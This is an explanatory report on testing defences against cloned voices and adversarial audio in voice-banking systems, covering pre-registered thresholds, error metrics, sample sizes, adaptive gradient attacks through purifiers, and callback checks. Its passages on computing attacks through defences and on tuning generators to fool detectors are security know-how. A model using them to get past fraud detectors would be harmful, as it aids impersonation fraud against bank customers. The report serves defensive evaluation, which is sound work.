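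The test needs replayed real speech as a control. Müller and colleagues warn that some detectors learn to treat poor audio as fake and then label every re-recorded clip as fake, which looks like perfect detection if the test contains only fakes. A defence that detects loudspeakers would also flag replayed real speech as well as replayed fakes. The test also needs live speech recorded in the same rooms, because genuine customers speak directly into the microphone.

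### Decisions to make before opening the test set

A tester who adjusts the experiment after seeing the results can find a favourable version of almost any defence. The following should be in writing beforehand:

- the exact version and settings of the defence, the detector, the verifier and the recogniser, with the data used to train each
- the number of times a diffusion purifier processes each recording, since its output varies between runs
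- every threshold, chosen on development recordings with different speakers and generators
- the attack methods, size limits and number of steps
- the rules for excluding recordings
- the comparison that will decide each claim, with its metric and sample size

Detection thresholds are easy to get wrong. The ASVspoof 5 challenge, which had 53 teams, scored detectors both with a threshold fixed in advance and with the threshold that turned out to work best. Wang, Delgado and colleagues explain in a second *ASVspoof 5* paper (2026) that the difference between the two scores helps distinguish a poor detector from a good one with a badly placed threshold.

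Excluding recordings can unintentionally bias a test in favour of a defence. Xue and colleagues discarded recordings whose transcripts no longer matched the original text after transmission. This is reasonable when building a collection of fakes, but it would bias a test of WaveGuard because it removes the recordings with the least stable transcripts.

The tester should count exclusions separately for real and fake speech. Elabid and Arar left a recording untrimmed if trimming would have reduced it to less than half a second. At their strictest setting, this exempted 4.70 per cent of the real recordings in In-the-Wild but 1.76 per cent of the fakes, so a larger share of the real recordings kept their silence. They chose that setting after seeing their first results and reported it separately from the main experiment.

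## Reading the results: error rates, sample sizes and attackers who adapt

Fixing thresholds before a test is of little use if the tester then reports only the equal error rate (EER), because the EER is measured at a threshold set separately for each set of results. Comparing EERs with and without a defence therefore usually means comparing error rates at two different thresholds, whereas a deployed detector has only one.

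Suppose a bank accepts calls that its detector scores above 0.5, and genuine callers score between 0.6 and 0.9. If a purifier lowered every score by 0.4, the EER would stay the same, because genuine speech would outscore the fakes by as much as before. But genuine callers would now score between 0.2 and 0.5, so the bank would reject them all. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the EER the same.

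They also measured the problem in one detector, whose EER was 0.21 per cent on ASVspoof 2019 and 11.2 per cent on In-the-Wild. That second EER understates the problem, because with the threshold from ASVspoof 2019 the detector rejected 78.7 per cent of the genuine recordings in In-the-Wild, while accepting only 0.3 per cent of the fakes.

The EER can also make an attack look weaker than it is. When Kayhan and Yan used Carlini and Wagner's method against the undefended detector RawGAT-ST, 97.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded at the detector's normal threshold, but the EER was only 20.7 per cent. Most of the perturbed fakes probably scored just high enough to pass but lower than most genuine speech. A higher threshold would have caught them, but a bank would not have known to raise it. The EERs in Kayhan and Yan's comparison of defences likewise do not show how many perturbed fakes would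 pass at a fixed threshold.

An operator may choose a new threshold after installing a defence, so a fair test includes results at both the old threshold and a new one chosen from development recordings that have passed through the defence. Adjusting the threshold automatically from unlabelled calls is riskier. Zhou and Wang tried one such method, which assumes that the highest-scoring quarter of recordings is genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter is fake. It reduced false rejections on In-the-Wild from 78.7 to 47.3 per cent, but on a collection that was 96 per cent fake it accepted every recording. The method would probably also fail at a bank, where nearly all calls are genuine.

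### Error rates at a fixed threshold

A report should give both the share of fakes accepted and the share of genuine speakers rejected at a fixed threshold, since a detector can improve either figure by worsening the other. The names for these measures vary. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 30107-3, is the international standard for testing whether biometric systems detect fakes presented to their sensors.

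| What the tester counts | Term in ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Term in ASVspoof |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that the detector accepts | Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | False alarm rate |
| Genuine speech that the detector rejects | Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Miss rate |
| Fakes that the whole system accepts, including the speaker verifier | Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | False acceptance rate for spoofs |

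The ASVspoof terms are easy to misread because a "miss" is a genuine speaker the detector rejects, and a "false alarm" is a fake it accepts.

The standard also defines a relative rate, RIAPAR, which adds the false rejection rate to IAPAR. If a system accepts 5 per cent of fakes and rejects 3 per cent of genuine customers, its RIAPAR is 8 per cent. A defence that stops more fakes only by rejecting more customers gains little on this measure.

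APCER applies to one "species" of attack at a time, meaning fakes made by the same method. For speech, the natural equivalent is one generator with fixed settings. ISO/IEC give the example of two systems tested on ten species. The first detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall rate of 90 per cent. The second detects 85 per cent of attacks from each species. The first has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get in every time.

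The standard covers only attacks at the capture device, such as a cloned voice played into a phone's microphone. It does not cover fake audio that an attacker feeds digitally into a call, which is the situation Wang, Delgado and colleagues assumed for the telephone track of ASVspoof 5. A supplier can measure the same error rates for digital attacks, but a test within the standard's scope provides no evidence about those attacks.

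### Putting a cost on each error

ASVspoof 5 replaced the EER as its main measure with a detection cost function (DCF):

DCF = β × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The weight β is the penalty for rejecting a genuine recording divided by the penalty for accepting a fake, multiplied by the number of genuine recordings expected for each fake. Wang, Delgado and colleagues assumed that the penalty for accepting a fake is ten times as large, and that 5 per cent of recordings are fake. There are then 19 genuine recordings for each fake, so β is 19/10, or 1.9.

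They report the DCF in two forms. The minimum DCF uses the threshold that works best on the test recordings, so it has the same weakness as the EER. The actual DCF uses a threshold computed in advance from β and assumes that each score is a log-likelihood ratio (the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the speech is genuine than if it is fake). With β at 1.9, the threshold is −log(1.9), or about −0.64.

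The detector with the lowest minimum DCF in the track that allowed outside training data did badly on the actual DCF. Wang, Delgado and colleagues explain that its scores ranged from 0 to 1, like probabilities. Every score was above the threshold of −0.64, so the detector would have accepted every recording. A simple conversion of the scores removed most of the problem. A poor actual DCF can be easy to fix, but the supplier has to do this before the system goes into use.

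A related measure, Cllr, measures how reliable the scores are as log-likelihood ratios, without fixing a single threshold. For a score s, the penalty is log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) if the speech is genuine and log₂(1 + eˢ) if it is fake. Cllr is the mean of the average penalties for the two classes. Confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. An uninformative detector that always outputs 0 has a Cllr of 1.

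When a speaker verifier works alongside the detector, the cost calculation must also include ordinary impostors who use their own voices. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) describes a measure called t-DCF, which multiplies the frequency, cost and error rate for each type of caller and adds the results. t-DCF requires separate decisions from the verifier and the detector. *a-DCF* (2024) proposes a version that works for any architecture, including a single model that does both jobs. For a bank, these measures are more informative than the detector's results alone, because a fake that the verifier would reject anyway does no harm.

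### A bank with 100,000 calls a day

In Kayhan and Yan's experiments, quantisation raised AASIST's EER on ordinary recordings from 1.17 to 4.08 per cent. The following illustration uses these laboratory EERs as if they were the rates at which a bank would reject genuine callers at a fixed threshold.

If the bank receives 100,000 calls a day and 20 are fake, it wrongly stops about 1,170 of the 99,980 genuine callers without the defence and about 4,080 with it, an increase of about 2,900. The defence can prevent at most 20 frauds a day, so it wrongly stops at least 145 additional callers for each fraud it prevents. Even if it catches every fake, only about one in 205 stopped calls is fraudulent.

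Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a fraud costs compared with a wrongly stopped call. A wrongly stopped caller may only have to answer another security question, while a successful fraud could empty an account. If one fraud costs as much as 1,000 wrongly stopped calls, the defence pays for itself by preventing three more frauds a day. If one fraud costs only as much as ten wrongly stopped calls, as in the ASVspoof 5 settings, the 20 frauds cost the same as 200 wrongly stopped calls, and the bank would be better off with no detector at all.

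With so few fakes and the same tenfold cost, β would be about 500 instead of 1.9, so the best system at ASVspoof might not be the best for this bank. *t-DCF* (2018) similarly criticised the EER as ill-suited to telephone banking, because nearly all callers are genuine. A buyer should therefore ask for the two error rates separately and weight them by the bank's own costs and fraud rate.

### How many recordings are enough

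If a defence misses none of 300 fakes, its true miss rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of no misses in 300 independent fakes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, so a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. After n recordings with no errors, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n. Showing that a defence wrongly stops fewer than one genuine caller in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 genuine recordings with no false rejections.

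When errors do occur, the usual 95 per cent interval around an error rate p is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an error rate of 25 per cent on 120 fakes, this gives 7.7 percentage points either way, or roughly 17 to 33 per cent. Kayhan and Yan's purifier, DGAP, had this error rate under their adaptive attack with AASIST. The interval is approximate because an EER also depends on the genuine recordings. Narrowing it to two percentage points either way would take about 1,800 fakes.

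Quantisation had an EER of 16.7 per cent in the same test, 8.3 points lower. If the two results came from separate samples of 120, the margin of error on that difference would be about ten points either way. The test therefore does not establish which defence is stronger against an adaptive attacker.

### Fakes from one generator

These calculations assume independent recordings, but fakes from one generator tend to share the same traces. If a defence detects the traces of one vocoder, it may catch all 300 fakes made with that vocoder and none made with another. The 1 per cent limit would then apply only to the generator in the test.

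Using several generators helps, but less than the total number of fakes suggests. Suppose a tester makes 30 fakes with each of ten generators, and the defence misses none of them. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of fakes per generator and r is the correlation between results for fakes from the same generator. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 300 fakes to the equivalent of 77 independent ones, which raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1 to about 4 per cent. If all the fakes from a generator gave the same result, the test would amount to ten observations, and the limit would be 26 per cent.

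Generators can also be related to one another. Wang, Delgado and colleagues compared speaker embeddings from all 32 attacks in ASVspoof 5 and found that attacks with the same underlying model and vocoder clustered together. Three versions of one TTS system therefore provide less evidence than three unrelated systems.

A tester can account for this by resampling whole generators. The tester repeatedly draws a set of generators at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the error rate for each set, and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. The same method works for speakers, because recordings of the same speaker also resemble one another. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) reports separate intervals from resampling matched recordings, eight groups of held-out data and 705 speakers. The groups keep families of generators apart.

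None of these intervals accounts for conditions absent from the test. Four of the best ASVspoof 5 detectors had EERs between 3.3 and 4.3 per cent on 6,000 recordings from that benchmark, enough to keep the sampling error below one percentage point. On five other collections, nearly all their EERs were above 10 per cent.

### Comparing results on the same recordings

The tester should run the same recordings with the defence on and off, then count how many results changed in each direction. Some fakes are easier to detect than others, and this paired comparison keeps that variation from obscuring the defence's effect.

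With AASIST, for example, Kayhan and Yan's EERs correspond to seven errors among 600 unperturbed fakes without a defence, 11 with DGAP and 23 with WavePurifier. They do not report which fakes changed, but the totals limit the possibilities. The evidence that DGAP does harm is strongest if four fakes were newly missed and none newly caught. Even then, if changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so chance could easily explain the result. The evidence against WavePurifier is weakest if it caught all seven fakes that were missed without a defence but missed 23 others. An imbalance that large would occur by chance only about one time in 200, so WavePurifier probably made detection worse. However, this comparison uses a separate EER threshold for each defence, and a proper test would keep the threshold fixed.

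The DGAP result also does not show that the defence is harmless. To support claim C, a supplier should state beforehand the largest acceptable increase in errors, such as half a percentage point, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below it. Otherwise, a small enough test would make almost any defence appear safe.

### Attacks computed through the defence

For claim B, the tester must also attack the defence and the detector together. Most strong attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to each audio sample would alter the detector's score. Some defences disrupt this calculation without being secure. Quantisation, for instance, rounds each sample, so a tiny change usually has no effect on the output and the calculated gradient is zero. The attack then fails to make progress, even though a successful perturbation may exist.

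Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem. The attacker runs the real defence to get the score, but substitutes a smoother function when calculating the gradient. The simplest substitute is a function that returns the audio unchanged.

The choice of substitute can decide whether an attack succeeds. Hussain and colleagues found that the simplest substitute was enough to defeat quantisation and filtering in WaveGuard, but not linear predictive coding (LPC) or mel inversion. They then wrote differentiable versions of those two transforms and defeated both, using a louder perturbation. If they had tried only the simplest substitute, LPC and mel inversion would have appeared far more secure than they were.

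Attacking a random defence takes a further step. A diffusion purifier, for example, adds different noise on each run, so a perturbation that works once may fail the next time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles this by running the defence several times at each step of the attack and following the average gradient. For LPC, which also uses random noise, Hussain and colleagues instead gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use.

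Kayhan and Yan combined BPDA with EOT, using the simplest substitute and 20 steps of eight runs each. This required 160 runs of the defence for each fake, so they tested only 120 fakes. Their results for adaptive attacks therefore show only that an attacker can do at least this well.

A reader can judge an adaptive test without checking the code. The report should show that the attack's success rate levels off as the number of steps and runs increases. It should also show that the attack nearly always succeeds when the perturbation is allowed to be very loud, because failure at that level suggests a faulty attack. If the defence is random, the report should also count repeated attempts. A fake with a 10 per cent chance of passing each call has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least one of five independent calls.

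### An attacker who changes generator

Someone using unperturbed fakes can adapt without gradients by trying another generator. Among the 16 attacks in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, AASIST's EER ranged from 8.93 per cent for XTTS to 59.99 per cent for MaryTTS, an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech. An attacker who could choose between them would use MaryTTS, so the average over all attacks would understate the risk to a bank.

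The most dangerous generator depends on the detector, so a list of dangerous generators drawn up for one detector may be wrong for another. MaryTTS was the hardest attack for detectors trained only on the challenge data, but among the easiest for those built on large pretrained speech models. The hardest attack for the second group was a pretrained version of YourTTS.

Attackers can also tune a generator. The experts who supplied the ASVspoof 5 attacks could submit trial fakes and learn how well these fooled a stand-in verifier and three stand-in detectors. One team then chose the version of its TTS system that best fooled the detectors, and another chose the version that best fooled the verifier. Few contributors used this feedback much, probably because of the effort involved, but the results show that it can produce stronger attacks.

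A new generator can also make the threshold unsuitable. *What You Train Is What You Get*, a 2026 study of gender bias in detectors, tried several ways of adjusting thresholds and reports a false positive rate above 70 per cent when the attack differed from the one used for calibration. It advises recalibrating whenever the attack changes. But a bank often cannot tell that attackers have switched generators, so a test should include a switch of generator without allowing recalibration.

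The tester should limit this search, for example to 20 generators with several settings each, and use development recordings to find the most successful ones. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a corresponding measure, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) of the most successful type of attack available to an attacker with a given level of knowledge and resources. The tester should then measure the final error rate on new fakes made with the chosen generators, because the worst result among many small samples is partly due to chance.

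### A checklist for the four claims

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Signs of a weak test |
|---|---|---|
| A. The defence flags unperturbed fakes | At a threshold set in advance, it flags clearly more fakes than matched genuine recordings. The fakes come from several unrelated generators that were not used in training, and the report gives results for each. | All the fakes carry perturbations; there is no genuine speech; the report gives only an EER or an average over generators. |
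| B. The defence keeps a fake-speech detector working when fakes are perturbed | At a fixed threshold, the detector again catches many of the fakes that it caught before the attack and missed after it. This includes attacks computed through the whole defence, on fakes that the speaker verifier still accepts. | The attacker does not know about the defence; the attack uses few steps and was still improving; even very loud perturbations fail. |
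| C. The defence can run ahead of a fake-speech detector without making it worse on ordinary speech | On the same unperturbed recordings, with the defence on and off, the confidence intervals rule out more than a small, pre-agreed rise in either missed fakes or rejected genuine speakers. | The tester processes only the fakes; the detector was already close to chance; the report relies on "no significant difference" in a small sample. |
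| D. The defence helps stop a voice from being cloned | At a fixed threshold, speaker verifiers accept clearly fewer clones made from protected recordings than from unprotected ones. This holds for several cloning systems, and after the cloner has tried current diffusion purifiers. | The test uses one cloning system; the cloner tries only compression or ordinary noise removal; nobody purifies unprotected recordings for comparison. |

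## Using both kinds of defence in one voice system

Until a speech recognition defence passes such tests on current fakes, a company should assume that the defence cannot detect a cloned voice, and should install a separate tool for each threat it faces. A telephone bank needs a fake-speech detector, a perturbation defence for the recogniser and a speaker verifier. A dictation app does not act on anyone's identity, so it may need only the perturbation defence. A newsroom checking a leaked recording mainly needs the detector.

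Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, describe the strictest form of voice login. The system asks the caller to repeat a random phrase t, and accepts the recording x only if three models all agree:

verifier(x, customer) and detector(x) and transcript(x, t)

An old recording of the customer fails because the words are wrong, and an impostor who reads out the phrase fails because the voice is wrong. A good clone gets both right, so only the detector can stop it.

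### Where to put the purifier

A purifier changes the audio, so its position determines what every later model receives.

| Arrangement | What the fake-speech detector receives | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier ahead of all the models | Purified audio | It may expose perturbed fakes | It may hide ordinary fakes or make genuine callers sound synthetic |
| Parallel branches | Original audio | The detector works as well as it did before | A perturbation aimed at the detector reaches it intact |
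| Parallel branches, with a second detector score for the purified copy | Both versions | It may expose perturbed fakes without hiding ordinary ones | Genuine callers have two chances of being rejected |
| Purifier behind a gate, as in DGAP | Original audio, unless light purification changes the score too much | Most recordings stay unaltered | An attacker who knows about the gate can try to stay below its threshold |

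Putting the purifier first is simplest to install, but it risks removing the traces of synthesis that the detector needs. With parallel branches, one copy of the incoming recording goes through the purifier to the recogniser, while the detector and verifier receive the original. The split should come before any noise reduction or trimming of silence, since these can also remove evidence of synthesis. Defences such as WaveGuard only flag recordings, so they can run on their own branch without affecting the other models.

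Parallel branches do not protect the detector from a perturbed fake. One remedy is to retrain the detector on perturbed audio. Another is to score both the original audio and the purified copy, and reject the call if either looks synthetic. The aim is to catch ordinary fakes in the original and perturbed ones in the purified copy. Kayhan and Yan did not include this combination among their nine comparison defences, and it could cause many false alarms if purification makes genuine speech look fake.

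In parallel branches, the models also process different versions of the call. If the purifier turned "fifteen pounds" into "fifty pounds", the bank would verify the customer but act on the wrong instruction. Reading the instruction back to the caller would catch this. The system could also transcribe the original audio and compare the two transcripts, which is WaveGuard's check with a purifier as the transform.

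### The cost of rejecting on either alarm

Suppose the fake-speech detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine calls and the perturbation detector wrongly flags 2 per cent. Out of 10,000 genuine calls, they flag 500 and 200. If the errors are independent, 10 calls appear in both groups, so a bank that rejects on either alarm stops 690 genuine calls:

1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.069, or 6.9 per cent

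The errors may not be independent, because a bad line could trigger both alarms. But the total must lie between 5 per cent, if one alarm is triggered only by calls that also trigger the other, and 7 per cent, if no call triggers both. A verifier that independently rejects 3 per cent of genuine customers would raise the total from 6.9 to 9.7 per cent. A customer with a poor line or an unusual voice could also fail on nearly every call without this being visible in these averages.

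The perturbation detector adds little protection against ordinary clones. Suppose the fake-speech detector catches 80 per cent of them, and the perturbation detector flags them only as often as it flags genuine speech, 2 per cent of the time. Rejecting callers flagged by either detector then catches 80.4 per cent of clones, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points, but stops 190 more genuine callers in every 10,000. If cloned voices are the bank's main concern, it would probably do better to make the fake-speech detector stricter until it alone stopped 690 genuine callers in every 10,000.

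Requiring both alarms to go off would be much worse. It would cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent but catch only 1.6 per cent of the clones.

The bank can respond differently to each alarm. A perturbation alarm means the system may have misheard the words, so the bank can ask the caller to confirm the payment on the keypad. If the fake-speech detector raises an alarm, the caller may be an impostor, and the bank should ask for another proof of identity. Most of the 690 callers would then be briefly delayed instead of turned away.

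### One model for both threats

Adversarially trained fake-speech detectors come close to being a single model that recognises both synthetic and perturbed audio, but they learn to ignore the perturbation, so they still classify perturbed genuine speech as bona fide. If a genuine customer's recording carried a hidden command, the detector would correctly accept it as human speech, and the command would still reach the recogniser.

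A joint detector would need two outputs, one for whether the speech is synthetic and one for whether someone has perturbed it. Its training data would have to include both real and synthetic speech, each with and without a perturbation. With a single label such as "attack", a model could look accurate by detecting only the easier kind. If half the attacks in a test were perturbed recordings and half were unperturbed synthetic speech, a model that detected every perturbed recording but no synthetic speech would still detect half the attacks.

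Other joint systems combine speaker verification with spoofing detection, as in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) and *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026). This suits a bank that wants one decision about the caller, but it does not protect the transcript. Combining the models does not remove the threat from perturbed fakes either. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes attacks designed to pass the verifier and the fake-speech detector at once.

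### Detecting the loudspeaker

A defence could cover both attacks if it detected something they both need. For example, to attack a smart speaker from across a room, someone has to play the hidden command or cloned voice through a loudspeaker.

In *Void*, Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues (2020) built a detector on this principle. It uses 97 measurements, most of which describe how a recording's power is spread across frequencies. In one of their examples, about 70 per cent of the power lay below 1 kHz in a live voice and below about 4 kHz in a voice played through a smartphone. Better loudspeakers spread the power less, but they produce fewer sharp peaks at low frequencies than a live voice does.

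Ahmed and colleagues trained Void on live and replayed human speech, then tested it on other attacks. It detected 99.7 per cent of 1,250 hidden voice commands, which sound like noise to people but which a recogniser transcribes as speech, and 90.2 per cent of 15,446 recordings of synthetic speech. Void is the best example of a shared defence because it detected both an attack on speech recognition and text-to-speech spoofing without retraining. Carlini and Wagner computed a different kind of attack, faint perturbations, which Void should also respond to if a loudspeaker plays them.

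The result for synthetic speech is weaker than it looks from the number of recordings, because Ahmed and colleagues generated only 1,300 fakes and re-recorded them with four loudspeakers at three distances. They call the result preliminary and recommend tests with more voices. All the synthetic speech they tested had been played through a loudspeaker, so there is no evidence that Void recognises synthesis itself.

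Void's accuracy depends heavily on the equipment. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.3 per cent on Ahmed and colleagues' recordings and 11.6 per cent on ASVspoof 2017, a public collection of replayed speech. Void caught only 81.1 per cent of the recordings played through one studio loudspeaker. Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (*Hello, It's Me*, 2021) rebuilt Void and tested it on synthetic speech played through a portable loudspeaker and a computer monitor. The EERs ranged from 5.1 to 12.1 per cent, depending on the classifier and the playback device.

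A phone can also detect the magnet in a loudspeaker. *MagLive* (2024) uses an ordinary smartphone's magnetic sensor to distinguish people from loudspeakers, and reports an EER of 0.77 per cent. This could protect an app on the customer's own phone, but not a call centre that receives only sound.

Loudspeaker detection fails if the attacker does not use a loudspeaker. Kassis and Hengartner point out that an attacker can feed audio directly into a banking app, or place a phone call from a computer. The generated audio is never played aloud, so there is no loudspeaker distortion or magnetic field for these defences to detect. The same is true of a fake recording uploaded as a file.

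### Reconstructing the vocal tract

Another physical approach looks for speech that no human throat could have produced. Because it examines the speech itself, it can in principle work on calls and files. In *Who Are You (I Really Wanna Know)?*, Blue, Warren and colleagues (2022) model the vocal tract as a row of connected tubes. For each pair of neighbouring speech sounds, their software uses the strength of different frequencies to estimate how wide the tract must have been at 15 points. For one pair, the fakes implied a tract about the size and shape of a drinking straw. The software labels a recording fake if most of its estimates fall on the fake side of thresholds learned from real and fake speech.

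The method caught 99.5 per cent of fakes from one voice cloning program and wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of genuine recordings when all of a speaker's sentences were joined together. With a single sentence, it caught 92.4 per cent of fakes. The same thresholds failed on nine clips from Lyrebird, a commercial voice generator. Blue and colleagues then chose new measurements using those clips and some genuine speech, and the method detected all nine. Because they tested the method on the same clips, this shows only that the Lyrebird clips differed from the genuine speech in some way. The physical principle may apply to every generator, but the detector still needed measurements that captured how each one violates it.

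The method offers no clear protection against adversarial audio. A perturbed recording of a real person still originates from a real vocal tract, and Blue and colleagues did not test whether a small perturbation would make the estimated vocal tract look impossible. Their software also needs a transcript to find where each speech sound begins and ends, so an attack on the recogniser could make the software measure the wrong sounds.

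The method depends on a transcript, and when Blue and colleagues ran it on ASVspoof 2019, the recogniser got nearly half the words wrong. They suggest that such errors could be used to filter out fakes before the main test. They attribute the errors to robotic-sounding speech, so the filter would miss fakes that are as easy to transcribe as human speech, which many current systems produce.

### Voice authentication from 2021 to 2026

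In 2021 a freely available cloning program could already get past some widely used products. Wenger and colleagues cloned the voices of 14 volunteers from 20 recorded sentences each, and the volunteers played the clones through a loudspeaker six inches from their own phones. Nine of the 14 got into their accounts on the messaging app WeChat, which asks users to repeat a fixed eight-digit number. For most of the nine, only one or two of their six cloned samples worked, but WeChat allowed six attempts a day, enough to try every sample.

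Cloned voices also succeeded in 62.2 per cent of 98 tests on Amazon Alexa, including commands to read email and make a donation. This is weaker evidence about cloning, because in a few further tests Alexa gave out private information in response to a different person's real voice.

Wenger and colleagues concluded that existing defences were inadequate. Besides Void, they tested AttackVC, the protective perturbation for voice conversion. It made cloning less successful, but at most 55 per cent of the protected recordings still matched the real speaker, so it also damaged the speaker's own voice. They treated spoofing as fundamentally different from adversarial attacks on speaker recognition, and suggested that new defences against adversarial examples might deal with those attacks.

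Two years later, Kassis and Hengartner were more optimistic about stopping ordinary spoofing, writing that the accuracy of fake-speech detectors, and their growing ability to generalise, "disqualifies spoofing attacks" in places such as banks. The two assessments concern different products, since Kassis and Hengartner note that consumer assistants such as Siri and Google Assistant do not use these detectors. But their experiments showed that altered fakes could get past the verifier, the detector and the transcript check all at once.

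Later results do not support the optimistic view either. Xue, Yi and colleagues trained detectors on public collections, and these detectors did badly on unperturbed fakes from newer generators.

Since then, the largest technology companies have been leaving the market. Amazon Connect Voice ID, a product for call centres, verified callers and gave each voice a spoofing risk score from 0 to 100, according to the *VoiceSpoofingRisk* documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* dates the product's launch to 2021. AWS stopped accepting new customers for it on 20 May 2025 and scheduled support to end on 20 May 2026.

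CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* describes a wider withdrawal from voice biometrics. It quotes a claim that Microsoft's Nuance Gatekeeper had not officially been on sale since July 2024, although customers were still buying it and Microsoft had set no end date. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* gives end dates of December 2025 for the cloud version and June 2026 for the version customers run themselves. Resemble AI sells a replacement, so a buyer should confirm those dates with Microsoft.

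These departures do not show that cloned voices defeated the products. CX Today says that voice biometrics for call centres was always a niche market, and that cost and privacy law put off many businesses. A consultant quoted by Biometric Update blamed Amazon's own handling of Voice ID. Investors are still funding specialist companies. Singal (2026), in *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*, reports that Modulate raised $25 million, and cites a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion checks a year by 2028. A bank that changes supplier needs to test the new combination of verifier, detector and purifier.

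### Checks that do not depend on the audio

Since every audio defence misses some fakes, a bank also needs checks that even a perfect voice clone would fail. Some popular checks, such as asking the caller to say a random phrase, do not stop a TTS system. Ahmed and colleagues suggest asking for a spoken password after an alarm, which helps only if the attacker does not know the password.

An employee listening to the call is not much of a safeguard either. Wenger and colleagues interviewed 14 computer science students by video call with the cameras off, and one of the two interviewers spoke only through a synthetic voice clone. No student objected during the interview, and all 14 gave the clone their student number. Wenger and colleagues suggest turning on the video or giving the speaker a verbal test, but fraudsters can now also fake faces on video calls.

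Calling back is a stronger check because it tests who answers a particular phone number. *Deepfake Impersonation* (CaraComp, 2026) advises hanging up and dialling a saved number, never the number that just called. CaraComp sells face recognition software and is not an authority on banking, but its reasoning is sound. The check fails if the fraudster has taken over the customer's phone number, or if the employee uses a number the fraudster supplied. In the alleged $129 million scheme, the lawyer employees were supposed to contact was also an impostor, so the number has to come from the company's own records.

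CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026) also lists confirmation in an app, delays and a second approver among the measures that banks are adding for large transfers. These work whatever form the deception takes. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the bank Fideuram. The headline calls it messaging fraud, whereas CaraComp attributes the loss to a call with a cloned voice. A fake-speech detector could have helped only if the fraudsters used a cloned voice, but a call to a known number could have exposed the fraud in either case.

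A bank should make these checks even when there is no audio alarm, because the most dangerous fakes raise none. Suppose it receives 100,000 calls a day and 2,000 request a payment to a new recipient. Rejecting every call that triggers either detector would flag about 6,900 genuine callers. Confirming all 2,000 payments through the app would take fewer checks and also cover the clones that both detectors missed.
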